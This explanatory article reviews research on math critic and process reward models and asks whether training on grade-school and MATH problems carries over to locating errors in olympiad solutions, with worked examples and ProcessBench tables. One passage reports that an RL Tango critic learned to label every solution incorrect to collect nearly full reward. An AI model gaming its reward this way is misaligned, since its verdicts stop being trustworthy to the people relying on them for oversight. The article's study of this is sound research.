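# Do math critics trained on easier problems still find errors in olympiad-level solutions?

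## What math critics are trained on and how their accuracy on harder problems is measured

A math critic is a language model that reads a worked solution to a mathematics problem and judges whether the reasoning is correct. It usually gives reasons and often gives the number of the first incorrect step. The model that wrote the solution is the solver (many papers call it the generator). Developers use critics to pick the best of several attempts or to reward a solver during training. Some also hope that critics will help people supervise AI systems on work that is hard for them to check, an aim known as scalable oversight.

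To train a critic, developers need solutions they already know to be correct or incorrect. These are easier to get when a program can compare a short final answer with an answer key, or when a paid annotator can easily follow the steps. Most training data therefore comes from grade-school word problems and school competitions, while the solutions that most need checking are olympiad-level or beyond. Easy-to-hard transfer refers to how well a model trained on easier problems does on harder ones absent from its training.

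### A flawed solution and its critique

One school competition problem asks for the whole number n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *PROCESSBENCH*, print an attempt at it by Qwen2-7B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba. In shortened form, with the steps counted from 0, it runs:

- Step 0: cosine repeats every 360°.
- Step 1: 568° − 360° = 208°, so cos 568° = cos 208°.
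- Step 2: cosine is symmetric about 180°, so cos θ = cos(180° − θ), and cos 208° = cos(−28°).
- Step 3: cosine is even, so cos(−28°) = cos 28°.

That leads to 28, but the right answer is 152. The error is in step 2, where the formula has the wrong sign, since cos(180° − θ) equals −cos θ. Cosine is symmetric about 180°, but the formula for that symmetry is cos θ = cos(360° − θ), which would have given 152° directly. Step 3 is true on its own but doesn't help, because it builds on the false result of step 2.

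Zheng and colleagues also print a critique by QwQ-32B-Preview, a larger Alibaba model that writes out long reasoning before it answers. The critique finds no error in steps 0 and 1. At step 2, it goes through several cosine identities before testing θ = 30°. Cos 30° is √3/2 but cos 150° is −√3/2, so the identity fails, and the critique names step 2 as the earliest error, as the human experts had.

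A process reward model (PRM) is a critic that gives each step of a solution a score or a right-or-wrong prediction, usually without writing out reasons. The first step it marks as wrong counts as its answer, so a PRM can be evaluated on the same test as a critic that writes prose.

### Four problem sets, from grade school to olympiad

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, released GSM8K, a set of 8,500 word problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. A bright middle-school student should be able to solve all of them. In one, Tina buys three 12-packs of soda for a party of six. Three people drink three cans each, two drink four each, and one drinks five, and the problem asks how many cans are left. The correct answer is 14, but the paper's sample solution adds an extra 3 to the number of cans drunk and gets 11. Cobbe and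 colleagues estimate that fewer than 2% of the problems have errors that break them.

MATH problems are clearly harder. In *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) gathered 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions and graded them from level 1 to level 5. The first few questions of the AMC 8, a contest for younger pupils, are often level 1, while questions from the AIME, an exam for students who did well in earlier rounds, are level 5. Hendrycks and colleagues gave 20 of the problems to a few university students, who had an hour and no calculator. One who disliked mathematics got 8 right, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 18. The cosine problem above comes from MATH.

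The other two sets are labeled olympiad-level, somewhat loosely. *OlympiadBench* (He, Luo and colleagues, 2024) contains 8,476 mathematics and physics problems from international and Chinese olympiads and from the hardest parts of the Chinese college entrance exam. Of the 6,142 mathematics problems, 2,133 come from competitions and 4,009 from entrance-exam material. About a fifth of all the problems ask for a proof, so they have no final answer that a program can check.

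In *Omni-MATH*, Gao, Song and colleagues (2024) collected 4,428 text-only competition math problems, from introductory contests up to the International Mathematical Olympiad. They took difficulty ratings on a scale of 0 to 10 from the Art of Problem Solving website and had the language model GPT-4o estimate ratings for contests the site does not cover. OpenAI's o1-mini, the best solver they tested, solved 82% of the problems rated 1 to 3 and 43% of those rated 7 to 10.

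One solver's scores give a rough idea of how much the problem sets differ in difficulty. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a small model tuned for mathematics, solves 83.6% of a 500-problem sample of MATH and 41.6% of OlympiadBench, according to figures collected in *RL Tango* (2025). Gao and colleagues report that it solves 33.2% of Omni-MATH. The model dates from 2024, so these scores don't indicate what solvers can do in 2026.

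### Labels from answers, from people and from repeated completion

The easiest training signal to collect is the outcome label, a right-or-wrong mark given to a whole solution by comparing its final answer with the key. To train their first critics, Cobbe and colleagues sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, marked each one by its final answer, and trained a second model to predict the mark. They noted that some solutions reach the right answer by flawed reasoning and are still marked right. An error in the key can also cause a correct solution to be marked wrong, as would happen with the soda problem.

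The most direct way to get a step label, a mark on a single step of a solution, is to ask a person. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) did this on a large scale at OpenAI in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. Their dataset, PRM800K, holds 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions that a version of GPT-4 wrote for 12,000 MATH problems. Annotators marked each step positive, negative or neutral (misleading or unhelpful but technically valid). To avoid spending this effort on obvious errors, they selected solutions with wrong final answers that their best PRM so far had rated highly, since each was sure to contain a mistake the PRM had missed.

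They also supervised only up to the first wrong step. Zheng and colleagues give a good reason for stopping there. If a solver writes x = 2 where x should be 3, the algebra that follows can be flawless and still not lead to the right answer, so it is unclear whether those later steps count as correct.

Monte Carlo step labels do away with the annotators. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, define a good step by its potential to lead to the correct answer, and they estimate that potential by trial. A language model takes the solution up to the step in question and finishes it N times. The soft label is the share of completions that end in the right answer:

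soft label = (completions that reach the right answer) / N

A step's hard label is 1 if at least one completion sampled from that step reaches the correct answer, and 0 otherwise. Wang and colleagues sampled eight completions per step on problems from GSM8K and MATH, and trained their process reward model (PRM) on the hard labels.

Suppose a model finishes the cosine solution eight times from the end of step 1, and five completions reach 152. The soft label for step 1 is 5/8 and the hard label is 1. From the end of step 2, most completions will keep the false identity and reach 28. But if even one corrects the wrong sign, the hard label for step 2 is also 1, and the training data marks a false step as good. The label measures whether this particular model can still reach the correct answer, which is related to but different from whether the step is valid.

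Generating eight completions for every step of every solution takes a lot of computing. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) reduces this with a binary search. It completes the solution from the middle step, and if no completion reaches the right answer, the first error is very likely in the first half, so the search continues there. Wrong labels are harder to remove. *SCAN* (2025) lists their high share and the amount of computing required as the method's main problems. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) points out that the estimate needs no human labels but still depends on the final answer. A critic therefore counts as outcome-trained if its training signal comes only from final answers, whether directly or through Monte Carlo step labels.

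Critics that write out their reasoning can also learn by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many critiques and training makes the well-rewarded ones more likely. The simplest reward needs nothing beyond an outcome label:

reward = 1 if the critic's verdict on the whole solution equals the answer check, and 0 otherwise

*RL Tango* uses this reward, plus a smaller one for following the required format, and trains the critic alongside the solver whose work it judges. An untrained solver is wrong most of the time, so the critic can get nearly full reward by labeling every solution incorrect, and in early runs it ended up doing this. Giving more weight to whichever kind of solution, correct or incorrect, was rarer in each batch fixed the problem.

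This reward does not depend on where the critic places the error, so the critic can learn to find the faulty step only as a by-product of learning to judge the whole solution. *RL Tango* reports that the critic's accuracy on single steps rose along with its accuracy on whole solutions in a toy task where the correct steps are known. The solver in this task takes the last letter of each word in a list and joins the letters together. However, a wrong letter nearly always makes the final answer wrong, so checking the answer is about as informative here as it could be.

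### How ProcessBench measures a critic

Early papers mostly graded critics by best-of-N selection. The solver writes N solutions, the critic scores them, and the experimenter counts how often the highest-scoring solution has the right answer. This is a sensible way to test a critic as a filter, but the result depends on the solver as much as on the critic, and the critic never has to find an error.

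How critics rank can depend on the test. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compares PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels, on labels from a language-model judge and on the human labels of PRM800K. The PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels did best and those trained on human labels did worst at choosing the best of eight solutions, but the order reversed when they had to locate errors.

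That comparison tested error location on ProcessBench, which Zheng and colleagues built at Alibaba. Most later work on critics also reports results on it. It contains 3,400 solutions: 400 to GSM8K problems and 1,000 each to problems from MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families wrote the solutions. Because some models split a solution into short pieces and others into long ones, Zheng and colleagues had another model redo the paragraph breaks so that each paragraph is roughly one logical step. They then sampled equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers.

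Annotators with doctoral-level mathematics marked the earliest error in each solution, or marked the solution as sound. An error could be a miscalculation, an invalid deduction, a misunderstood concept or a missing justification. The annotators hesitated when they did not know how to solve a problem themselves, so Zheng and colleagues eventually gave them the reference solutions. Three annotators judged each solution, with up to two more if those three disagreed. Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of the solutions because no three of the five annotators gave the same answer. They discarded a few more because the final answer was wrong but the annotators had found no error.

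Among the flawed solutions kept in the benchmark, the first three annotators agreed on 67% for GSM8K but only 48% for Omni-MATH, so the "true" location of an olympiad error is less certain, and some of a critic's misses there may be arguable. The discards probably raise critics' scores. Zheng and colleagues concede that they may have removed particularly challenging problems, in which case ordinary olympiad solutions are harder to judge than those in the benchmark.

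For each of the four subsets ProcessBench gives two percentages. Error-location accuracy (E) is the share of flawed solutions in which the critic names the correct first wrong step. The acceptance rate (A) is the share of sound solutions that it passes as correct. The headline score, F1, is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × E × A / (E + A)

F1 is a harmonic mean, so it stays close to the lower of its two numbers. A critic that approves everything has an acceptance rate of 100 but an F1 of zero, and one that objects to everything also scores zero.

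Take Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K, a PRM that Zheng and colleagues trained themselves. They started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, replaced the part that produces text with one that marks each step right or wrong, and trained it on PRM800K, leaving out every problem that also appears in ProcessBench. Its training problems are thus all from MATH. On GSM8K it locates 53.1% of first errors and accepts 95.3% of sound solutions:

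F1 = 2 × 53.1 × 95.3 / (53.1 + 95.3) = 68.2

On Omni-MATH the two figures are 29.8% and 86.3%:

F1 = 2 × 29.8 × 86.3 / (29.8 + 86.3) = 44.3

F1 drops by 23.9 points, and nearly all of the drop comes from errors that the critic missed or put in the wrong place. If error-location accuracy (E) had fallen to 29.8 while the acceptance rate stayed at 95.3, F1 would have dropped to 45.4, compared with 65.7 if only the acceptance rate had fallen. On olympiad problems, then, the critic mainly fails to locate errors in flawed solutions, and it does not reject correct ones much more often. E does not distinguish between accepting a flawed solution and flagging the wrong step in one.

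### A lower score and a lost training gain

Harder problems, longer solutions and stronger solvers could each contribute to the 23.9-point drop from school problems to olympiad problems, and the lower score on Omni-MATH cannot separate their effects. Solutions average about five steps for GSM8K and about eight for Omni-MATH. The solvers are stronger because Zheng and colleagues left the weakest ones out of the two olympiad subsets, and a stronger solver's mistakes may well be harder to spot.

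A critic can score lower on hard problems than on easy ones and still be far better on the hard ones than it was before training. The training gain measures whether the training carried over. It is the trained critic's score minus the score of the model it was trained from, on the same test set. Much of the disagreement about critics comes from using the drop in score between easy and hard problems to judge the training gain on hard problems, or the reverse.

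For the same PRM, the measured drop on harder problems depends on whether we compare its scores or its gains from training. Zheng and colleagues also tested its starting model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, by prompting it to act as a critic. It accepted every sound GSM8K solution but located only 15.5% of the errors, for an F1 of 26.8. On Omni-MATH its F1 was 12.7. Training raised F1 by 41.4 points on GSM8K, to 68.2, and by 31.6 points on Omni-MATH, to 44.3. The trained critic's F1 is thus about a third lower on Omni-MATH than on GSM8K, while its gain in points is roughly a quarter smaller. Relative to the starting score, the improvement is larger on Omni-MATH (3.5 times the starting score, against 2.5 times on GSM8K).

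Subtracting a model's score before training from its score after training isolates the effect of training only if both scores are measured the same way. The untrained model had to write a critique and choose a step number, while the trained one only marks steps, so part of the gain may come from the change of format rather than from better error detection. Often there is no score for the untrained model. *RL Tango* reports an average F1 of 43.9 across the four subsets for its critic, which was trained from the base model Qwen2.5-7B. Its comparison table omits that base model and lists Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a version with further training, at 32.6. The 11.3-point difference is therefore between two models trained differently from the same base, and doesn't show how much the critic improved on its own starting point.

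## The case that training on easier problems carries over

Checking a solution is usually easier than finding one. Solving the cosine problem takes some trigonometry, but substituting θ = 30° is enough to show that the identity in the attempted solution is false. Much of a hard solution also consists of ordinary steps, such as expanding a bracket or converting a unit. A critic that has learned to check such steps on school problems might therefore check them just as well in a hard solution that nobody can mark. If so, developers need labels only for easy problems and can use the critic to pick out or reward good solutions to hard ones.

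Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) make and test this argument in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*. They consider a setting with many solved problems and a few important open ones, such as the Millennium Prize Problems. A solver trained on the solved problems may struggle with the open ones, but a critic can help it improve if the critic loses less skill than the solver.

The premise comes from complexity theory, which studies problems whose solutions are quick to check but may be slow to find. The analogy is loose because solutions in complexity theory have a form that can be checked mechanically, while an olympiad solution written in prose can skip its hardest step with the word "clearly". Experiments are therefore needed to show how far the premise holds for written mathematics.

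### Critics trained on the easier levels of MATH

Sun and colleagues trained on problems, solutions and answers from levels 1 to 3 of MATH, and allowed themselves only the questions from levels 4 and 5. They used the 7-billion and 34-billion-parameter versions of Llemma, an open model family built for mathematics, and tested on MATH500, a 500-problem sample. The training data came from PRM800K, which has human step labels, and from MetaMath, a collection of solutions written by ChatGPT, for which they used Math-Shepherd's Monte Carlo step labels.

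They compared PRMs with two other kinds of critic. An outcome reward model (ORM) learns from outcome labels and gives a whole solution one score. The other, which they call an OPRM, learns from both outcome and step labels and scores the steps and the final answer.

There are two ways to use such scores on a batch of solutions. One is best-of-N selection. The other is weighted voting, in which every solution votes for its own final answer and the critic's score sets the weight of the vote:

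weight of an answer = sum of the critic's scores for all solutions that end in that answer

In one level-5 problem, a robot takes 2.5 hours to travel a kilometer and 90 seconds to cross a hallway at the same speed. The correct length of the hallway is 10 meters. Of the sampled solutions, 139 mixed up the units and gave 36 meters, while 99 gave 10, so a plain majority vote gives the wrong answer. Weighting the votes by the OPRM's scores gives the right one, because the scores add up to 23.7 for 10 meters and 11.3 for 36.

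Weighted voting with a critic trained on the easy levels beat plain majority voting throughout, and its lead was larger on levels 4 and 5 than on levels 1 to 3. The 34-billion-parameter critic helped the smaller solver a lot, and the 7-billion-parameter critic still helped the larger one. The best result, 52.5% on MATH500, used the larger model and 1,024 solutions per problem. Majority voting over 256 solutions reached 46.0% with the larger solver trained on the easy levels, and 46.4% with one trained on all five levels. The extra samples may explain some of the difference.

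The critics' lead is larger on hard problems, but this doesn't quite support Sun and colleagues' conclusion that critics carry over better than solvers. On easy problems the majority answer is often right already, which leaves a critic little to correct, so the lead could grow with difficulty even if the critic became less accurate. Their solvers also carried over rather well. When each solver wrote a single solution per problem, one trained only on easy levels scored 0.8 to 3.2 points lower on the full test than one trained on all levels.

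With PRM800K, the ORM and the PRM performed about equally, though the PRM was slightly ahead on hard problems. The OPRM beat both. With MetaMath, adding outcome data to the PRM did not clearly improve it. Sun and colleagues suspect this is because Math-Shepherd's labels already come from final answers.

The ORM's result is the more encouraging one for anyone who hopes to rely on cheap labels. Its verdicts agreed more often with the PRM's than with the outcome labels it was trained to predict. Sun and colleagues adopt the explanation that a model can recognize sound steps more easily than it can work out the answer internally and compare it with the solution's. On that account, a critic learns something about steps from outcome labels, even though the labels contain no information about any single step.

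The second use of a critic is to supply rewards in reinforcement learning. The critic can score solutions to hard problems, while an answer key supplies the reward on easy ones. Sun and colleagues tried this with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and with iterative DPO, which trains the solver on pairs of better and worse solutions. The table gives results for the 7-billion-parameter solver on MetaMath data, as the percentage of MATH500 problems solved.

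| Training after imitation of easy solutions | Levels 1–3 | Levels 4–5 | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.1 | 14.9 | 28.8 |
| PPO, easy questions, answer key | 50.8 | 15.3 | 32.2 |
| PPO, all questions, answer key for all | 50.8 | 13.4 | 31.2 |
| PPO, all questions, answer key for easy ones, critic for all | 53.8 | 16.0 | 34.0 |
| Iterative DPO, easy questions, answer key and critic | 53.8 | 16.0 | 34.0 |
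| Iterative DPO, all questions, answer key for easy ones, critic for all | 49.6 | 10.7 | 29.2 |

The solver that practised on hard questions with only the critic to judge its work scored 16.0% on levels 4 and 5, compared with 13.4% for the solver that had the true answers to those questions. On PRM800K data, the scores were 14.9% and 10.7%. Sun and colleagues also note that 34.0% is higher than the best earlier reinforcement-learning result, 33.0%, which used problems from all levels.

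These differences are small. The percentages imply that about 262 of the 500 test problems are at level 4 or 5, so the rise from 14.9% to 16.0% is three problems and the lead over the true answers is about seven. The solver that reached 34.0% with iterative DPO never practised on hard questions. When Sun and colleagues added hard questions to that method, with the critic as judge, accuracy on levels 4 and 5 fell to 10.7%. Reward from the critic on hard problems helped under one algorithm and hurt under the other, so the reinforcement learning results are weaker evidence than the voting results.

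Sun and colleagues also ran a version of the experiment on programming problems. They trained an ORM on introductory problems and used it to choose among 16 programs written by a 34-billion-parameter solver. Compared with a single attempt, this raised the number of interview-level problems solved from 18 to 32 out of 300, and the number of competition problems solved from 1 to 3 out of 100.

### Critics trained on grade-school problems

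Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, tried a much larger jump in difficulty than the step from MATH level 3 to level 4. They trained critics on GSM8K alone and tested them on MATH and college mathematics. Unlike Sun and colleagues' critics, theirs write out reasons before giving a verdict.

To build the training data, Zhang and colleagues sampled 50 solutions to each of about 7,200 GSM8K problems and kept at most 16 correct and 16 incorrect ones per problem, judging correctness by the final answer. Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro then wrote several critiques of each solution. It was given another solution that had reached the right answer, which made errors easier to spot. The team kept a critique only if its verdict matched the answer check. They also dropped every solution for which half or more of the critiques disagreed with the check, to guard against misleading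 labels from the answer check.

They then trained Gemma models, Google's small open models, to write such a critique and finish with "Yes" or "No". The critic is never given the extra solution, in training or in use. They used only final answers to decide which critiques were good enough to train on. The critics are therefore outcome-trained, though they also learned from Gemini's way of explaining errors.

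One critique can go wrong, so the critic writes K of them (32 by default) and averages the probability that it gives to "Yes" at the end of each:

score = (1/K) × sum over the K critiques of P("Yes" | problem, solution, critique)

On MATH500, the solver alone solved 28% of the problems. When the largest critic chose among 32 solutions per problem, the figure rose to 44.6%, which was also better than taking the most common answer. An older kind of critic, which outputs a score without written reasons, was trained on the same GSM8K problems. The critic that writes reasons matched the older critic's best-of-32 result with 6.4 times fewer solutions, or about five per problem. This reduces only the solver's work, since the critic writes 32 critiques of each solution, or 160 per problem, while the older critic outputs just 32 scores.

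One MATH solution gives a hint of what carries over. The solver had to simplify −1 + 3(x − 8)/2 and wrote (3/2)x − 23/2, where the constant should be −13. The critic that gives no reasons scored the solution 0.827 out of 1. The critic that gives reasons redid the expansion, got −13 and answered "No". The problem involved a parameterized line, which does not appear in grade-school word problems, but the faulty step was plain arithmetic with brackets.

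The results by topic fit this reading. Zhang and colleagues' critic beat the one without reasons at all five MATH levels, and its lead was largest in prealgebra, algebra and precalculus. Sun and colleagues' OPRM carried over best in algebra, intermediate algebra and precalculus, and worst in counting and probability. In counting problems, people often miss a case or count one twice, and each line can still look fine. This may explain the pattern, but neither group tested it.

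Among critics trained on the same easy problems, accuracy on MATH rose with size from 2 to 9 billion parameters, both in choosing among solutions and in classifying single solutions as right or wrong. Training also mattered, since the Gemma critics did better than Gemini 1.0 Pro, a more capable model that was only prompted to grade.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the critics on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams with sections on mathematics from elementary school to college. Gemini 1.0 Pro was the solver. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly.

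| MMLU section | Solver alone | Critic without reasons | Critic with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 80.1 | 90.6 | 91.1 |
| High-school mathematics | 52.2 | 74.8 | 76.1 |
| College mathematics | 47.6 | 53.0 | 56.1 |
| Abstract algebra | 37.9 | 50.0 | 53.5 |

Written reasons help more as the mathematics gets harder, adding half a point in elementary mathematics and 3.5 points in abstract algebra. But most of the improvement doesn't depend on them. In abstract algebra, the critic without reasons accounts for 12.1 of the 15.6 points. It is rather surprising that a model trained to score everyday word problems helps at all with abstract algebra.

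None of these figures measures the effect of training alone. The starting points, 28% on MATH500 and 37.9% in abstract algebra, are the solver's scores with no critic, and an untrained Gemma critic would probably have produced some of the improvement. The comparison with a prompted Gemini is the closest to a control, but Gemini is a different model.

MATH is also not olympiad-level. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of step-by-step judgments on recent open-ended problems, classes earlier tests of this kind built on MATH as "Easy". The 2024 gains also come from older models. *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) reports that a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, given only a prompt, had F1 scores of 77.7 on the OlympiadBench part of ProcessBench and 76.6 on the Omni-MATH part. The PRM trained on PRM800K scored 44.3 on Omni-MATH. Critics trained by reinforcement learning now start from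 models that already have much of this skill, so the 2024 gains are a poor guide to how much training on easy problems adds today.

### Longer lists of words

Zhang and colleagues ran two more tests in which they could control difficulty exactly. One was the last-letter task that *RL Tango* also used, and the other was sorting a list of words alphabetically. The critics, built on the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma, trained on lists of two to four words. The test lists were longer, with six words for the last-letter task and five for sorting.

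A program wrote the training critiques, so they contained no mistakes. For the proposed order "apple, courage, cell", the critique first confirms that the words match those in the problem. It then checks each neighboring pair in order, accepts "apple, courage", rejects "courage, cell" and answers "No".

Averaged over the two tasks, the solver got 5% of the longer lists right on its own and 45.3% when the critic chose among its solutions. A perfect critic choosing from the same solutions would score only slightly higher, because it would still fail on every list for which the solver never produced a right answer.

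The test is about as favorable to transfer as possible, because a longer list only requires a few more repetitions of a comparison the critic already knows perfectly. Olympiad problems tend to have longer solutions, and the word-list results suggest that a critic can cope with extra length when each check is familiar. But the results don't show whether it can check new kinds of steps, such as an invariant or a clever construction, that grade-school training never covered.

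### Solvers trained on easy problems

Research on solvers supports the same side. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, asked how much a model loses when it learns from easy examples and then faces hard questions. They compared it with the same model given hard examples and with the same model given none:

supervision gap recovered = (Easy − None) / (Hard − None)

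All three terms are scores on the hard test questions. Suppose a model answers 40% of them correctly without examples, 60% after hard examples and 56% after easy ones. Easy examples then produce 16 of the 20 points gained from hard examples, or 80%.

Hase and colleagues measured this on school science, college-level science and mathematics, general-knowledge questions and GSM8K. They defined difficulty in seven ways, including school grade and number of reasoning steps. On GSM8K, easy problems had two or three steps and hard ones had six to eleven. Training on easy data usually recovered 70% to 100% of the gap, across models from 7 to 70 billion parameters and several training methods. Accuracy still fell as test questions became harder.

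They also found that easy data can be the better choice even when only hard questions matter. This happens when hard examples are too expensive to buy many of, or when their labels contain more errors. Both conditions are likely for olympiad solutions, on which even the ProcessBench annotators often disagreed.

Their explanation is that easy examples bring out skills the model already learned in pretraining. Some of their results came from putting only eight or ten worked examples in the prompt, which is too few to teach a model college physics. If the same is true of critics, then training on GSM8K teaches a model to check solutions using what it already knows, and a model with no grasp of olympiad techniques would gain little from easy labels.

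The difference in difficulty between training and test problems also matters. In a case from Hase's talk slides, *CHAI Presentation*, the share of the gap recovered falls from 74% once that difference is large enough, but is still 57%. No similar figure exists for Zhang and colleagues' jump from GSM8K to MATH, because they did not report results for a critic trained on MATH.

Newer work extends the pattern to reinforcement learning. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?*, Lin, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen models on everyday planning problems. Each problem lists the steps of a task, how long each step takes and which steps must wait for others, and the model must find the shortest possible total time. Each problem can be drawn as a graph, with steps as points and constraints as arrows. They trained on 802 problems with at most 14 points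 and arrows in total, and tested on larger ones too.

Reinforcement learning with a reward for the right answer improved results on the larger problems more than any other method tested. Two methods that trained the models on written-out reasoning also helped, but training on answers alone did not. Accuracy fell with every method as the problems grew, and the skill did not reliably transfer from graphs or code to ordinary language. *Language-based Trial and Error Falls Behind in the Era of Experience* (2026) describes a similar result for Rubik's Cube, where a language model trained on cubes with fewer scrambling turns also solved cubes with four and five.

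Like the word lists, larger planning problems and deeper scrambles require more steps of the same procedure. Results on them are good evidence that models can solve longer problems than those they trained on, but weaker evidence that models can solve problems that need new ideas.

### Ranking solutions and locating errors

Sun et al. and Zhang et al. judged their critics mainly by how many more problems the solver got right with their help. A critic can do well on that measure and still be bad at finding errors. Suppose a solver writes four solutions to one problem, and only solution A is sound. The critic scores each solution and names the first wrong step in any it scores below 0.5.

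| Solution | True first wrong step | Critic's score | Step the critic names |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | none | 0.80 | none |
| B | 2 | 0.40 | 5 |
| C | 3 | 0.30 | 3 |
| D | 6 | 0.10 | 2 |

Best-of-4 selection picks A, so the problem counts as solved. The critic found the right step in only one of the three flawed solutions, for an error-location accuracy of 33%. If the critic had scored A at 0.35 before training, with everything else as in the table, selection would have picked B and the problem would have counted as a failure. Training would then have turned a failure into a success without changing error-location accuracy.

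The absolute scores can also be far off without affecting selection. If we halve all four, A still comes first, but it now scores 0.40, so the critic rejects the only sound solution. This drops the critic's acceptance rate, and therefore its F1, to zero.

Zhang and colleagues give an example of a critique that correctly rejects a solution but misidentifies the first incorrect step. In a GSM8K problem, Carol spends 4 hours writing a song, half as long recording it and 90 minutes editing it, and the task is to find the percentage of the time spent editing. The solution correctly adds 4 + 2 + 1.5 to get 7.5 hours, but then divides 90 minutes by 7.5 hours to get 12% instead of 20%. The critic's verdict is "No", with a score of about 0.25, which is enough for selecting among solutions. But the critique would count as a miss on ProcessBench because it marks the addition as the first incorrect step.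 It claims that the solution should have converted the 90 minutes to 1.5 hours there, which the solution had already done.

Sun and colleagues tested how accurately their models judged single steps and whole solutions, using equal numbers of right and wrong cases so that guessing would score 50%. Their PRM judged 80.4% of steps correctly but only 63.5% of solutions. The ORM judged 64.3% of steps and 71.7% of solutions correctly. The OPRM was close to the PRM on steps, at 79.8%, and the most accurate on solutions, at 74.4%. The most accurate model on steps was therefore the least accurate on solutions, much as the ranking of PRMs reversed between best-of-eight selection and ProcessBench in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*.

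Sun and colleagues wanted to get more right answers out of a solver, so the outcome figure matters more for their purpose. They note that judging steps better does not necessarily make a critic more useful to the solver. Someone who wants to know where an olympiad proof goes wrong needs the step figure, particularly for hard problems. Sun and colleagues give it only for MATH solutions as a whole, not separately for levels 4 and 5.

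## The case that critics trained on easier problems fail on olympiad ones

ProcessBench tests whether a critic can find the faulty step in an olympiad-level solution, which best-of-N selection and weighted voting don't measure. Zheng and colleagues published it in December 2024. They tested five PRMs that other groups had released and concluded that such models usually don't generalize to problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH.

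They also tested their own PRM, trained on PRM800K, and a range of general language models that had no training as critics and were only prompted to find the first error. The table shows F1 for three of the PRMs and two of the prompted models. The last column is the Omni-MATH score divided by the GSM8K score.

| Critic | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
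| Skywork-PRM-7B | 70.8 | 53.6 | 22.9 | 21.0 | 30% |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 65% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, prompted | 76.2 | 61.8 | 54.6 | 52.2 | 69% |
| o1-mini, prompted | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 | 88% |

Skywork-PRM-7B outscores the PRM trained on PRM800K on the grade-school problems in GSM8K, but gets less than half that PRM's score on the olympiad-level problems in Omni-MATH. Choosing between the two by GSM8K score would therefore mean using the weaker critic for olympiad work.

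Zheng and colleagues blame how developers label steps. Monte Carlo labels depend heavily on the model that finishes the solutions, so they may not fit steps that another model wrote. They also go wrong when a solution reaches the right answer through a false step, which happens more often on hard problems. Both problems apply to Math-Shepherd and to two PRMs from the RLHFlow project, which use roughly the same method. Skywork has the steepest fall in the table, but Zheng and colleagues don't describe how it labeled its data, so their explanation covers that fall least.

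### Models without critic training fall too

A good part of the drop comes from the test itself, because prompted models, which were not trained as critics on easy problems, also did worse on Omni-MATH than on GSM8K. Of the thirteen that scored at least 50 on GSM8K, ten kept between 50% and 70% of that score on Omni-MATH, and Llama-3-70B kept only 38%.

By comparison, the PRM trained on PRM800K looks ordinary at 65%, and Math-Shepherd's PRM is at the lower edge of the usual range. Only the four Skywork and RLHFlow PRMs, which kept 30% to 44%, are clearly below that range. The finding that PRMs fail on olympiad problems comes mostly from those four models.

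The PRM trained on PRM800K also kept a larger share than the model it started from, which kept 47% when prompted as a critic. This is evidence against the idea that what a critic learns from easier problems only works on easier problems.

The prompted models had two advantages in this comparison. Some were much larger, with 70 billion parameters or more compared with 7 or 8 billion for most of the PRMs. The open ones also wrote eight critiques of each solution and took a majority vote, while a PRM scores each solution once. Voting made a large difference for QwQ-32B-Preview, the reasoning model whose critique found the false cosine identity. With eight critiques, it scored 88.0 on GSM8K and 61.3 on Omni-MATH. With a single critique, written by always choosing the most likely next word, it scored 70.9 and 34.6. Its Omni-MATH score was therefore 49% of its GSM8K score with one critique, compared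 with 70% with eight.

Skywork's PRMs and the one trained on PRM800K all come from the Qwen2.5-Math family, so the difference between keeping 30% and keeping 65% probably comes mostly from their training data or training method. The way Zheng and colleagues turned Skywork's scores into verdicts could also have contributed.

### Skywork's cut-off score

Most of the PRMs on ProcessBench mark each step right or wrong. Skywork's give each step a score, and a step counts as wrong if its score falls below a chosen cut-off. Zheng and colleagues chose the cut-off that gave the highest F1 on GSM8K and applied it to all four subsets. If a PRM gives lower scores to olympiad mathematics in general, correct steps may fall below a cut-off that worked for grade-school problems.

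Skywork-PRM-7B accepted 82.9% of sound GSM8K solutions but only 31.9% of sound OlympiadBench solutions. To see how much the cut-off mattered, Zheng and colleagues chose it again for each subset using that subset's own labels, which gives the highest F1 that any single cut-off could reach there.

| Subset | Cut-off chosen on | Error-location accuracy | Acceptance rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OlympiadBench | GSM8K | 17.9 | 31.9 | 22.9 |
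| OlympiadBench | OlympiadBench | 18.9 | 48.1 | 27.1 |
| Omni-MATH | GSM8K | 14.0 | 41.9 | 21.0 |
| Omni-MATH | Omni-MATH | 14.4 | 58.1 | 23.1 |

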